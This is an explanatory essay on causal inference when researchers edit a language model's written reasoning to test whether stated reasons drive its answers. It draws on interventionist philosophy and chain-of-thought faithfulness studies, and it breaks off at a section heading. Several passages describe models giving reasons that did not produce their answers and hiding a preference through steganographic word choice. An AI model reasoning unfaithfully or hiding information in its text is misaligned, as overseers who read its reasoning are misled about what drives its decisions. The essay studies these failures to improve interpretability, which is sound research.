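# Fat-handed interventions when editing a model's stated reasons

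## Stated reasons, causal tests and the meaning of "fat-handed"

A fat-handed intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects more than its target. If an experimenter changes X to see what happens to Y, a fat-handed manipulation also affects Y by a route that does not run through X. When Y changes, the experimenter can't tell from that alone whether X had anything to do with it. The term comes from the literature on causal inference. It applies to research in which people edit the reasons a large language model has written on the way to an answer, to find out whether those reasons made a difference. Almost any such edit changes other things in the text as well.

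### Editing a model's reasoning text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many models write out reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. A stated reason is a consideration that the model's own text gives for its answer.

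Each new token depends on the text before it, so an experimenter can intervene partway through the model's reasoning. She stops the model, deletes, replaces, inserts or rewords some of the text, and has the model continue as if it had written the altered version itself. The continuation is everything the model writes from that point on, including the answer. Tokens are usually sampled randomly, so a single continuation proves little. Experimenters therefore generate many continuations from the same point and count how often each answer occurs, a procedure called resampling.

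Suppose an employer gives a model a job description and the CVs of two candidates, A and B, and asks which to hire. The model writes, "A has led a team of ten, which the post requires, so A is the stronger choice," and recommends A. To test whether the stated reason, A's experience of leading a team, affected the recommendation, a researcher replaces the whole sentence with "A lives near the office." and lets the model continue. The model now mostly recommends B.

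The edit changed more than the stated reason, so the result doesn't show that team leadership influenced the recommendation. The edit removed the stated reason, as the researcher intended, but it also shortened the sentence from seventeen words to five and removed the phrase "so A is the stronger choice". That phrase is explicit answer text, meaning words in the reasoning that state the final answer outright. If the reasoning already states that A is the stronger candidate, the model may well recommend A whatever came before that statement. Removing the statement can therefore change the recommendation even if team leadership never had any influence.

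The shorter length and the missing declaration are accompanying changes, meaning things an edit alters besides the reason under test. More subtly, the new sentence also introduces its own weak consideration and may read oddly in a comparison of professional qualifications. Researchers call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. A remark about where A lives could easily be off-policy here.

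### Supporting an answer and causing it

Leading a team of ten supports recommending A, and we can tell this without an experiment because the post requires such experience and anyone can check the CV. Whether this reason produced the recommendation is a separate question. Philosophers distinguished between reasons that support a conclusion and reasons that produce it long before language models existed.

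A person can have a good reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a manager might promote the colleague with the best sales record because the two are friends, even though the record would justify the promotion. The usual reference for this distinction is Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Davidson argued that the reason someone acted on differs from a reason they merely had in that it caused the action. Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons were causes. His account concerned human agents, with beliefs and desires, and whether a language model has either is disputed. The editing experiment can go ahead without settling this, because the experimenter only has to treat the stated reason as a feature of the text that is present or absent.

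The hiring model could be in the manager's position. It may recommend A because A's CV came first in the prompt, or because of the name of A's university, and the sentence about the team may just be a respectable reason that didn't affect the recommendation. Faithfulness is the degree to which reasoning text correctly represents what produced the answer. The quality of an argument doesn't show how faithful it is, because a model can write a sound justification that had no influence on the answer or a foolish one that determined it.

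Collecting more transcripts does not settle the question either. Suppose the researcher samples a thousand unedited responses to the same hiring question and finds that the model recommends A more often when it mentions the team. An earlier sentence, such as a warm remark about A's CV, might have made both the mention and the recommendation more likely. To find out whether the mention itself affects the recommendation, she has to change the text herself, and make the right kind of change.

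### What makes a change an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward has built a theory of causation around defining the right kind of change. He starts from the idea, described in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007), that causes are potential means of manipulating their effects. X causes Y if and only if Y changes when X is changed in a suitable way.

The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "suitable", as Woodward's barometer example shows. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the reading doesn't affect the storm. If an experimenter changed the reading by changing the pressure, the chance of a storm would change too, and she would wrongly conclude that the reading affects storms. If she instead moved the needle to randomly chosen values, the correlation between the reading and storms would disappear,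 and she would correctly conclude that the reading has no effect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Woodward uses it in an encyclopedia entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, to define the size of an effect as a difference between two settings. In the hiring case, let X be 1 if the reasoning text contains the reason about the team and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if the model recommends A and 0 if it recommends B. The effect of the stated reason is then

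E[Y | do(X = 1), B] − E[Y | do(X = 0), B]

where E stands for the expected value and B (not the candidate) for the background circumstances, here the same model, the same prompt and the same preceding text. With Y coded in this way, each expected value is just the probability that the model recommends A, which resampling can estimate. The background belongs in the formula because the effect of one cause can depend on the values of the others. Leading a team might decide a close contest and make no difference when the other candidate lacks a required licence.

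The formula assumes that the experimenter sets X by a genuine intervention. In the encyclopedia entry, Woodward puts four conditions on I, the experimenter's manipulation of X. The first concerns only I and X. The other three refer to a particular outcome Y, so a manipulation can be an intervention on X with respect to one outcome but not another.

| Condition | In symbols | How a hiring experiment could break it |
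|---|---|---|
| M1. I alone determines X. | I → X, and no other arrow into X | The researcher asks the model to leave the team out, and it sometimes mentions the team anyway. |
| M2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. | No path I → … → Y without X on it | The edit also removes "so A is the stronger choice". |
| M3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. | No C with both C → I and a path C → … → Y that avoids X | The researcher edits only those transcripts in which the model already sounded unsure about A. |
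| M4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the way from I through X to Y. | Z keeps its value, for every cause Z of Y off the path I → X → Y | The researcher runs the edited transcripts on a newer version of the model. |

A drug trial shows how easily an experimenter can miss a breach of M2. Let X be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the experimenter's act of giving the drug. The drug itself does nothing, but receiving treatment has a placebo effect, so patients who get the drug recover more often. The experimenter controls who takes the drug, so M1 holds, and she can satisfy M3 by choosing the patients at random. Taking the drug is still correlated with recovery but does not cause it, because giving the drug affects recovery through the placebo effect, which violates M2.

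Woodward uses the example against the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who tried to explain causation in terms of free human action. The experimenter in the trial acts freely, but her action still does not qualify as an intervention. Similarly, whether a researcher's edit to a transcript qualifies does not depend on whether the researcher made it deliberately, with one particular reason in mind.

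Leaving the explicit answer text out of the analysis does not help either. Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* sets out the definitions from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) and points to an asymmetry in them. Whether X counts as a direct cause of Y depends on the set of variables under study, but whether I counts as an intervention does not. If removing the answer text affects the answer, the edit therefore fails M2 even if the researcher's diagram contains only "reason" and "answer". The fourth condition is also worded more broadly in the book than in the encyclopedia entry. I must be statistically independent of every cause of Y on a route that avoids X. This covers coincidences, such as a software update between the unedited and edited runs.

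All four conditions are causal claims, so comparing the two versions is not enough to show that an edit meets them. The experimenter also has to know, or find out, whether length affects this model's recommendations and whether a declared conclusion does. Critics have called Woodward's theory circular for this reason. Woodward replies that the experimenter need not already know whether X causes Y, only a good deal about the other routes from I to Y. That seems a sufficient answer for experiments, though she still has much to find out about those routes.

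### Two ways for a hand to be fat

In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Richard Scheines, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, states the same requirements using causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. In a simple experiment, he writes, the manipulation should directly cause X, have no arrow linking it to Y, and be "ideal", meaning that it totally determines the probability distribution of X. If X and Y are associated after such a manipulation, X causes Y, because the manipulation has removed every other connection that could have produced the association.

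A fat-hand intervention breaks the pattern in one of two ways. The arrow from X to Y is what the experimenter wants to learn about, so the diagrams leave it out:

```
(a)   I → X          (b)   I → X
      I → Y                I → Z → Y
```

In (a) the manipulation, I, causes Y directly. X and Y will then vary together because I changes both, whatever the relation between X and Y. Scheines calls this form fatal to causal inference. In (b) the manipulation affects Y through a third variable, Z. Scheines's remedy is to condition on Z, which means checking whether X and Y are still associated among cases with the same value of Z. Among those cases, the path through Z cannot explain any difference in Y.

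Removing "so A is the stronger choice" fits diagram (b), where Z is the presence or absence of explicit answer text. To condition on Z, the researcher needs to compare texts that match in whether they include the phrase but differ in what they say about the team. Her original edit doesn't provide such texts, because it removed both the phrase and the words about the team. Eberhardt and Scheines mention in a footnote in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that fat-hand interventions can amount to correlated interventions on two variables, which describes her edit well. She could begin to separate the two with a control edit, which makes the accompanying changes but leaves the reason under test in place. In this case, she would cut the concluding phrase, keep the words about the team, and see how this affects the recommendation.

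Whether a case is fatal or manageable can depend on which variables the graph includes, because Scheines defines an arrow as direct only relative to those variables. In the drug trial, if nobody records what the patients expect, the placebo effect looks like an arrow straight from treatment to recovery, and the trial falls under (a). If researchers measure the patients' expectations and add them to the graph as Z, the same trial falls under (b). Some fatal cases are therefore curable, provided that someone can identify and measure an intermediate variable that carries all of the extra influence. Drug researchers usually give the comparison group a placebo instead. In the trial Scheines uses as an illustration, a coin flip assigns each patient with depression either St John's wort or a placebo, so everyone gets some kind of treatment.

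Researchers who edit text have a harder job, because Z could be length, tone, position, fit with the neighbouring sentences, or anything else in the wording that the model might respond to. Some accompanying changes are unavoidable, since a different reason needs different words. Woodward's original definition has no exception for them. A manipulation that causes X and Y along separate paths fails the third condition in Woodward's book (M2 in the table) even when there is no other way to change X, as Baumgartner and Gebharter show for the behaviour of a whole and of its parts in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*.

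Scheines distinguishes fat-handed interventions from what he calls treatment bias, in which something that causes the manipulation is also connected with Y. A researcher who edits only the hesitant transcripts introduces this bias, even if her edit is otherwise clean. Choosing transcripts at random removes the bias but doesn't fix a fat-handed edit, because the edit still removes the concluding phrase from each chosen transcript.

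A fat-handed intervention also doesn't show that the stated reason had no effect. In the hiring case, the team may have mattered a great deal, and the missing phrase may have mattered too. The researcher can't infer from the changed recommendation that the team mattered.

### Hard and soft interventions

Interventions also differ in how completely they control their target. Eberhardt and Scheines call an intervention structural, or hard, if it alone determines the distribution of X, so that P(X | I) replaces the factor P(X | causes of X). A parametric, or soft, intervention changes the distribution but lets the existing causes still influence X, giving P(X | causes of X, I). Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of randomly assigning people to drink wine or abstain, which is hard because social status then no longer influences who drinks. Adding $10,000 a year to people's existing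 incomes is soft, because education and family background still help to determine what they earn. Replacing a sentence in the reasoning text is hard because the CVs and the model's earlier remarks no longer influence which sentence appears there, although they remain in the text and can still affect the answer directly. An instruction in the prompt to consider management experience is soft, since it only makes the sentence about the team more likely. Some authors, including Eberhardt, use "surgical" to mean hard. Woodward's encyclopedia entry uses it for a change that can affect Y only through X, which is the opposite of fat-handed. Whether an intervention is hard is independent of whether it is fat-handed. When the researcher replaced the sentence about the team with the one about the office, the intervention was hard because she completely controlled the text at that point, but it was also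 fat-handed because she removed the declared conclusion along with the reason.

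## Stating which causal claim the edit will test

A researcher who says that a stated reason "caused" a recommendation could mean at least three things. The hiring example includes the stated reason "A has led a team of ten, which the post requires."

The wording claim is that these words, simply as a string of text, changed the answer. It means that the model recommends A more often with them in the transcript than with certain other words in their place. The content claim is that the meaning of the words changed the answer. If so, another sentence with the same meaning should have much the same effect, and a sentence of similar length and tone about something else should not. The prior-influence claim is that A's experience of leading a team had already moved the model towards A before it wrote the sentence, and that the sentence reports this.

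The wording claim can be true while the content claim is false. Suppose the model tends to recommend whichever candidate its reasoning text mentioned last. Then "A owns a blue folder" would help A as much as the sentence about the team. The prior-influence claim can be true when both of the others are false. If the team led the model to choose A while it was processing the CVs, deleting the sentence about the team afterwards might not change the recommendation.

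Which claim matters depends on why someone is asking. An employer who reads transcripts to check for bias mostly wants to know about prior influence. Someone asking whether writing out an argument helps a model solve problems is more interested in content.

### Which arrow the edit tests

Let Q be the prompt, R the reasoning text and Y the answer. H is the inner consideration, meaning whatever in the model's internal processing corresponds to A's having led a team, before the model writes anything about it. H doesn't appear in the transcript and may not exist as a separate item inside the model, which is one reason some researchers work on internal activations instead. The arrows below show possible influences, and any of them may be missing in a particular case. They omit other routes from Q to R and Y.

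```
unedited run         edited run

Q → H                Q → H
H → R                edit → R
H → Y                H → Y
R → Y                R → Y
```

In the edited run, the researcher decides what the text contains, so the arrow from H to R disappears, but the arrow from H to Y stays. When she compares the answers that follow two versions of the text, she tests the arrow from R to Y.

The wording claim and the content claim are both about the arrow from R to Y, but they differ in what counts as a value of R. For the wording claim, every distinct string is a different value. For the content claim, all strings that give the same reason count as one value, and the researcher has to say which strings those are. The prior-influence claim is about the arrow from H to Y. For the sentence to report that influence, there must also be an arrow from H to R, which the edit removes.

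The arrows into and out of R act at different times. H can affect the sentence only while the model is writing it, and the sentence can affect the answer only afterwards, when the model processes it as input. Most current language models work from left to right, so what a model computes at one position cannot depend on later positions. Changing a sentence in the reasoning text therefore does not change anything the model computed from the CVs. If A's experience was already decisive at that stage, it can remain so after the sentence about it is removed.

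To test prior influence, the researcher has to change something earlier. She could prepare two versions of A's CV, one that mentions the team and one that does not, and have the model answer immediately:

E[Y | do(CV = team), R = ∅] − E[Y | do(CV = no team), R = ∅]

Here ∅ means no reasoning text. A positive difference would suggest that the fact can affect the recommendation without a written reason. It wouldn't prove that the fact did so in runs where the model reasons at length first. The CV without the team is probably also shorter and less impressive in general, so this test can be fat-handed too.

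### Why the effect of the whole text can be measured

In most observational research, two things may go together because some unseen factor influences both. With a language model there is little room for such a factor. If the weights (the numbers that training has set) stay fixed and all the text is visible, the probabilities of the possible answers depend on that text and nothing else. For a given prompt q and reasoning text r,

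P(Y | do(R = r), Q = q) = P(Y | R = r, Q = q)

The left side describes the case where someone pasted r into the transcript, and the right side the case where the model wrote r itself. The two sides are equal because the model computes the same thing from the same tokens, whoever supplied them. The inner consideration H doesn't change this, since it is also computed from the text and can't vary while the text stays the same.

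The effect of replacing one reasoning text, r, with another, r′, is then

Δ = P(Y = 1 | q, r) − P(Y = 1 | q, r′)

where Y = 1 means that the model recommends A. Suppose the model recommends A in 90% of 400 continuations from the original text and in 30% of 400 continuations from the edited one. The estimate of Δ is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of just under 3, and no influence from outside the text can account for it. If the model carries on reasoning before it answers, the estimate averages over everything it might write next, including continuations in which it brings up the team again.

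A researcher who only wants to know what the whole replacement did can stop there. Her X is the entire text, so the edit changes nothing besides X and is not fat-handed. The trouble starts when she credits the 60 points to one part of the text. Let p(x, z) be the probability of recommending A, where x is 1 if the text gives the reason about the team and 0 if it does not, and z stands for all the other features that might matter, such as length, tone and explicit answer text. The edit changes x from 1 to 0 and also changes z to z′. Its effect divides into two parts:

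p(1, z) − p(0, z′) = [p(1, z) − p(1, z′)] + [p(1, z′) − p(0, z′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the accompanying changes while the reason stays in place. The second is the effect of removing the reason from a text that already has the accompanying changes. The researcher has measured p(1, z) and p(0, z′), but not p(1, z′), which would come from a control edit. Until she measures it, the first bracket could account for all 60 points.

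The equation for whole texts fails when part of the input is hidden. Some companies show users a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the original, so the answer depends on text that the researcher can neither see nor hold fixed. Editing the summary may have no effect, or it may add a second account of the reasoning alongside the original. Some reasoning is also missing from the transcript if a system carries internal vectors, and not only words, from one step to the next. Hidden instructions or stored memories are less of a problem if they stay the same in every run, because they are then part of the fixed background. If they vary between the unedited and edited runs, they may cause the difference in answers.

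### Accurate reports and words that do work

Measuring the effect of the text still leaves open whether the text is an accurate report. The blogger nostalgebraist presses this point in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*. According to the post, research on faithfulness has mostly tested a simple chain:

question → reasoning text → answer

If the chain is correct, the answer depends on the reasoning text alone, or P(Y | q, r) = P(Y | r) for every question q. Researchers have often called this property faithfulness. Nostalgebraist argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the ordinary sense, in which the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

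A model's stated reasons can be accurate without causing its answer, because one process can produce both. On an easy question, a model may have the answer before it writes anything. It can then correctly report what led to that answer, even though the text did not affect the answer. In the graph, the process H has arrows to both the text R and the answer Y, and R has no arrow to Y.

Showing that the answer depends on the text is not sufficient to show that the stated reason is the real one, because the answer may depend on the text in a way that a reader would never guess. Nostalgebraist's example is steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. The hiring model might write about team leadership while its choice of words encodes a preference for A's university, and that preference might then settle the recommendation. The recommendation would depend entirely on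 the text, but team leadership would not be the real reason for it.

There are four possible combinations in the hiring case:

| | The written words affect the answer | The written words make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | The model adds up A's years of management job by job, and needs each subtotal in the text to get the next. | The model settles on A because of the team while processing the CVs, then writes that down. |
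| Inaccurate report | The model leans towards A because A's CV came first. It writes about the team instead, and that sentence strengthens the preference. | The model chooses A because A's CV came first, and the sentence about the team changes nothing. |

An edit can help to tell the left column from the right. It can't tell the top row from the bottom.

The experiments nostalgebraist discusses most closely come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and not at all for others. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it when a certain conclusion is already guaranteed, and they see no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful. This wording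 is careful, because post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, as in the top right of the table.

Larger models scored as less faithful on these tests. Lanham and colleagues suggested that larger models can more often answer confidently without the text. As evidence, they found that a model's results were closely related to how often its answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. The measure seems to reflect how easy the questions are for a given model, as well as anything about honesty. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later paper that examined whether the pattern holds for other models, calls the measure a proxy because it records how much the answer depends on the text.

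Lanham and colleagues raise the possibility that reasoning text helps only because extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words mean. The wording claim would then be true of almost any text of the right length. Nostalgebraist replies that a long string of identical dots does not normally give the same benefit. Models need special training to benefit from the dots at all, and they still benefit less than from real reasoning text, because dots carry no information from one step to the next. This is good evidence that the model uses information in the words when a problem needs many dependent steps. It doesn't show which information the model uses, and a choice between two candidates may not need many steps.

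*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient", but for a different claim: that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Nostalgebraist thinks reading the reasoning text is one of the better ways to learn about a model, and objects only to dismissing the text because the simple chain has failed a test. A text can be informative without being enough to rely on, so the two positions are compatible.

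Models also give inaccurate reports outside artificial set-ups. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* examined realistic prompts with no planted bias. It found unfaithful answers to pairs of questions at rates of 16.3% for Sonnet 3.7, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1, all models from 2025 or earlier.

### Surgery on a mind and on a transcript

Philosophers of psychology have argued over a similar problem about people. In *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, Campbell applies interventionism to mental causes and asks how reasons can be causes. He sees a difficulty with hard interventions, which suspend the usual causes of whatever they change, because the usual causes of a belief include the person's grounds for holding it.

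Suppose Maria accepts a job because she believes it pays well, and she believes this because she has read the contract. To test whether the belief led her to accept, an ideal experimenter would set the belief directly, so that the contract no longer influenced it. Maria would then hold the belief for no reason, and her actions might reveal little about how the same belief works in someone who has grounds for it.

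Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses Campbell's claim that interventionism needs amending before it can apply to psychology. Campbell thinks the problem arises because interventions are required to be "surgical", which in this debate means hard. An obvious reply is to allow soft interventions too. For example, the experimenter could show Maria a corrected contract with a lower salary, and she would change her mind for a reason. But the correction might also make her distrust the employer, which could affect her decision regardless of what she believed about the pay. Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, expects most psychological interventions to be both soft and fat-handed, and argues that there are currently no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them.

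These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their arguments to transcripts is an extrapolation. If a researcher pastes "A has led a team of ten" into the reasoning text, she learns what the model does with a reason it did not arrive at by itself. That is a fair test of the content claim, which concerns the effect of a reason once it is in the text, but a poor test of prior influence, because the edit cuts the link between the sentence and whatever would normally have produced it.

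This differs from Maria's case because the imagined experimenter sets her belief, whereas the researcher sets only some words and leaves the CVs in the prompt. If A's CV mentions the team, the model has grounds for the pasted sentence. If it doesn't, the sentence conflicts with the prompt and the model may disregard it. Nostalgebraist compares this to a machine that takes over a person's voice. Someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, and the machine makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to supply the last word, and you correctly say "French". An experimenter who expects answers to follow from the preceding words would count that answer as unfaithful. A model that ignores a pasted reason may be in the same position, particularly when the text is off-policy.

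The researcher could also use a soft intervention, changing A's CV and letting the model write its own reasons. The model would then produce any sentence about the team in the normal way, but the CV could also affect the recommendation without going through that sentence. For testing the content claim, a hard edit that inserts or removes a reason the prompt supports seems better, provided she can deal with the other changes the edit brings.

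Eronen's other main worry is that psychologists can realistically achieve causal control only over groups, and that findings about groups don't reveal what causes what in an individual. This is less serious for language models because a researcher can run the same model from the same point in the same text thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person.

Even so, the result is a general claim about what tends to happen from that point. Lerman (2023), reviewing Campbell's 2020 book in *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell*, explains that Campbell now thinks facts about interventions cannot capture everything we mean by mental causation. Randomised trials can establish that humiliation causes depression in general. But Campbell thinks we find out what led someone to accept a particular job offer by tracing the actual process, which we do by imagining that person's point of view,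 guided by what they said and did. Lerman worries that our dealings with other people may not expose mistakes in this kind of understanding as reliably as the physical world exposes mistakes in perception. Campbell also holds that such mental processes are unique to humans, so his account does not justify reading a model's transcript in this way.

The gap between general and particular claims remains in the hiring case. If A's share of the recommendations falls from 90% to 30% when the researcher replaces the passage, the passage clearly affects what the model tends to recommend. But the model still recommends A in 30% of the edited runs, so we can't tell from these figures whether the passage produced the recommendation in the one transcript the employer received.

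## Deciding which accompanying changes spoil the test

A researcher may want to know whether the meaning of "A has led a team of ten" affected the recommendation, but she can't change that reason without also changing the words the model processes. If an intervention may affect the answer only through the reason, then apparently no edit, however careful, qualifies, and every experiment on stated reasons is fat-handed. Philosophers of mind have argued over the same problem for thoughts and brain states.

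### Why no edit seems to qualify

Philosophers say that one property supervenes on another when it cannot change unless the other changes too. The reason a text gives supervenes on its wording, provided that the surrounding text stays fixed. But the wording can change without changing the reason. "A has managed ten people" gives more or less the same reason in other words, so the reason is not identical to any one string. The relation isn't causal either, because writing the words is itself giving the reason, rather than an event that produces the reason a moment later.

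Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, turns this relation into an argument about Woodward's 2003 definitions. His example involves a mental state, the brain state it supervenes on and a physical effect of that brain state. With the reason, the wording and the answer in their places, the argument goes like this:

1. The reason causes the answer only if there could be an intervention on the reason with respect to the answer.
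2. Such an intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of the answer that lies on a route bypassing the reason.
3. The wording causes the answer.
4. The reason supervenes on the wording, is not identical to it, and is neither its cause nor its effect.
5. From 3 and 4, the wording affects the answer by a route that does not include the reason.
6. From 2 and 5, an intervention on the reason must be independent of the wording.
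7. From 4, every change in the reason comes with a change in the wording.
8. So there can be no intervention on the reason, and the reason does not cause the answer.

In the diagram, the double arrow stands for supervenience and the question mark for the causal relation in dispute:

```
reason  ───?───→  answer
  ⇑                 ↑
wording ────────────┘
```

In the philosophy of mind, premise 3 depends on the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The premise is hard to deny for a language model, because the model computes its answer from the tokens alone, so the argument is, if anything, stronger for transcripts than for minds.

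Baumgartner thinks the argument is valid but its conclusion is false, because scientific investigation should settle whether higher-level properties have effects of this kind. So he thinks a premise must be wrong. One way to avoid the conclusion is to identify the higher-level property with the lower-level one. In the hiring case, the reason would then be the same thing as its exact wording, so every paraphrase would be a new reason and the content claim would be the same as the wording claim. The other way is to change the definition of an intervention.

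### Woodward's exemption

Baumgartner was answering the philosophers Shapiro and Sober, who had objected that arguments of this type require an impossible comparison. To remove the reason while holding the wording fixed, the researcher would need the sentence "A has led a team of ten" to stay in the text without conveying that A has led a team. Shapiro and Sober would hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not whatever X supervenes on.

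Woodward takes a similar view. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a 2011 preprint, he argues that his critics are mistaken about what to hold fixed. The journal version, published in 2015, amends his definition so that an intervention on a higher-level variable automatically counts as an intervention on its supervenience base, the lower-level variables on which it supervenes. Under this definition, the path from the edit through the wording to the answer no longer disqualifies the edit, and premise 2 of the argument fails. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward again rejects the demand that such interventions leave the lower level unchanged.

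Baumgartner considered an exemption of this kind in his own paper and found it unsatisfactory. Suppose the researcher changes the reason, and the wording with it, and the recommendation changes. The wording alone may have caused this, or both the wording and the reason may have. No exempted intervention can distinguish these possibilities, because every such intervention changes both the reason and the wording. Woodward's theory was supposed to guarantee "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations", but no manipulation could reveal this causal difference. Baumgartner argues that anyone who concludes that the reason was a cause has assumed what is in dispute.

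*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses Alexander Gebharter's claim that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, which combines causal graphs with probabilities, vindicates the original argument against mental causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still consider that argument one of the most prominent threats to mental causation.

Someone editing transcripts can leave open whether a reason has any causal power beyond that of the words that state it, because both possibilities predict the same answers after every edit. The content claim is only about how the recommendations differ between texts that give the reason and texts that don't, which can be tested without settling that question.

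A more practical difficulty is that the exemption may excuse too much. If the researcher may change the wording however she likes because the reason supervenes on it, then she may also change the length, the tone and the phrase "so A is the stronger choice", since these are all aspects of the wording. The exemption would then wrongly count replacing the whole sentence with "A lives near the office." as a good intervention.

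### Surgery within a level

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, look for a limit on acceptable fat-handed interventions. They study constitution, the relation between what a system does and the activities of its parts that make up that behavior. One of their examples is an amplifier whose overall gain comes from the gains of its two transistors. Changing the overall gain requires changing what at least one component does, so every intervention on it affects both the system and its parts.

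Some of these interventions are still misleading. If someone hits the amplifier with a hammer and smashes both a transistor and a disconnected heat sink, the gain changes, but the heat sink plays no part in the amplification. Baumgartner and his co-authors therefore require an intervention to be "horizontally surgical", which means that it must directly change at most one behaviour on each level below the whole, and that if the part and the whole both change, they must change simultaneously. The hammer blow fails because it directly changes two things on the same level. The simultaneity condition rules out a working heat sink as part of the amplification, because the heat sink warms up as an effect of what the transistor does.

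They prove that if a horizontally surgical intervention on a part changes both the part and the whole, the part is a constituent of the whole. They assume that any change in the whole involves a simultaneous change in some constituent on each lower level, and that simultaneous changes can't cause one another. If the part weren't a constituent, a real constituent on the same level would have had to change too. Neither change could have caused the other, so the intervention must have changed both directly, which contradicts the requirement that it change only one thing on that level.

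This doesn't solve the researcher's problem, because the method identifies what something consists of and she wants to know what it causes. Applied to her sentence, it might show that the words "a team of ten" are part of the reason, which she can see by reading it. The simultaneity condition wouldn't help her separate the reason from the sentence's other features either, because they all change at the moment she edits it. Hardly any edit would meet the limit of one change per level, since swapping a single noun can alter the meaning, length and rhythm together.

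The distinction between levels is still useful. A reason and the words that express it are on different levels, and they have to change together. The same text expresses both the reason about the team and the announcement that A is the stronger choice, but either could appear without the other. Having to change the words along with the reason therefore doesn't justify changing the announcement too.

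### A working rule for edits

We can infer a working rule from these philosophers' debate, although none of them was writing about edited transcripts. For each accompanying change, the researcher asks whether the changed feature could vary while the reason stayed the same. If it could, Woodward's exemption should not cover it, and she has to control for it. If it couldn't, changing the feature is part of changing the reason.

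Controlling a feature means either holding it fixed or varying it independently of the reason. Exact wording is a special case. It can vary while the reason stays the same, so the experimenter has to control it, but she can't hold it fixed while she changes the reason. She can instead express each reason in several ways and check that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

She also has to say what the reason is before she can apply the rule. The size of the team can vary if the reason is that A has the leadership experience the post requires, but it can't vary much if the reason is that A has led a large team. She should decide this before she sees any results. Otherwise she could defend a doubtful experiment by counting an inconvenient feature as part of the reason.

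Length clearly needs a control, because a reason can be stated at greater length without becoming a different reason. For example, "A has led a team of ten, which the post requires" can become "A has at some point been in charge of a team of ten people, and this is something that the post requires."

The same is usually true of position. The sentence about the team could come before or after a sentence about salaries and still give the same reason. But suppose the model compares the candidates' qualifications, languages and references, finds them equal, and then writes, "That leaves the team, which only A has led." This reason presents the team as the remaining difference, so it makes sense only after the other comparisons. Moving it to the top would change the reason as well as its position.

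A stated conclusion such as "so A is the stronger choice" can normally be separated from the reason too, and needs a control. But the reason's support for A is part of the reason, so the researcher can't remove it. If the post requires team leadership and only A has it, a reader can work out the recommendation even if it isn't stated.

In arithmetic, it may be impossible to edit a reasoning step without also editing the stated answer. If the question asks for a sum and the last step is "17 + 25 = 42", changing 42 to 43 changes both. If the model then answers 43, it may simply have copied the number. An earlier step would be a better test, because its result isn't also the final answer.

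### Why confidence is harder

One could say that "A has certainly led a team of ten" and "A may have led a team of ten" give the same reason, A's leadership of a team, stated with different confidence. The rule would then treat confidence like length. One could also say that possibly having led a team is a different and weaker reason for hiring someone than having led one, which would make confidence part of the reason.

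Both descriptions are sensible, and they can lead to different measured effects. Dong describes the general problem in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Suppose X supervenes on three lower-level variables under one plausible understanding, but on only two of them under another. If the disputed variable has a significant effect on Y, then the effect of X on Y is ill-defined, because people who disagree about X will disagree about what an intervention on X has to change. Dong's main example is race, where a dispute over what race is makes it unclear what changing someone's race would involve. In the hiring case, the disputed variable is confidence.

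What the confidence is about also matters. "A has led a team of ten, which clearly makes A better" expresses confidence in both the fact and its importance. "A has led a team of ten, which might count for something" states the same fact but gives it less weight. An emphatic tone could add a third kind of confidence without changing either judgement. Tone therefore seems separable from the reason, but doubt about the fact or its importance often isn't.

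If the researcher deletes the sentence, she also can't hold the model's confidence in it fixed. She can replace it with another statement expressed with equal confidence, but she is then testing the difference between two confidently stated reasons rather than the effect of deleting one.

The researcher can define her X as the fact about the team, stated without any hedge, and keep expressions of certainty the same in the texts she compares. Her question is then clear, but Dong warns that a simplified variable may no longer be the one people were interested in. If the model's transcripts usually say that A "appears to have" led a team, the employer may not learn much about those transcripts from an experiment on the unhedged claim.

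### One description, many texts

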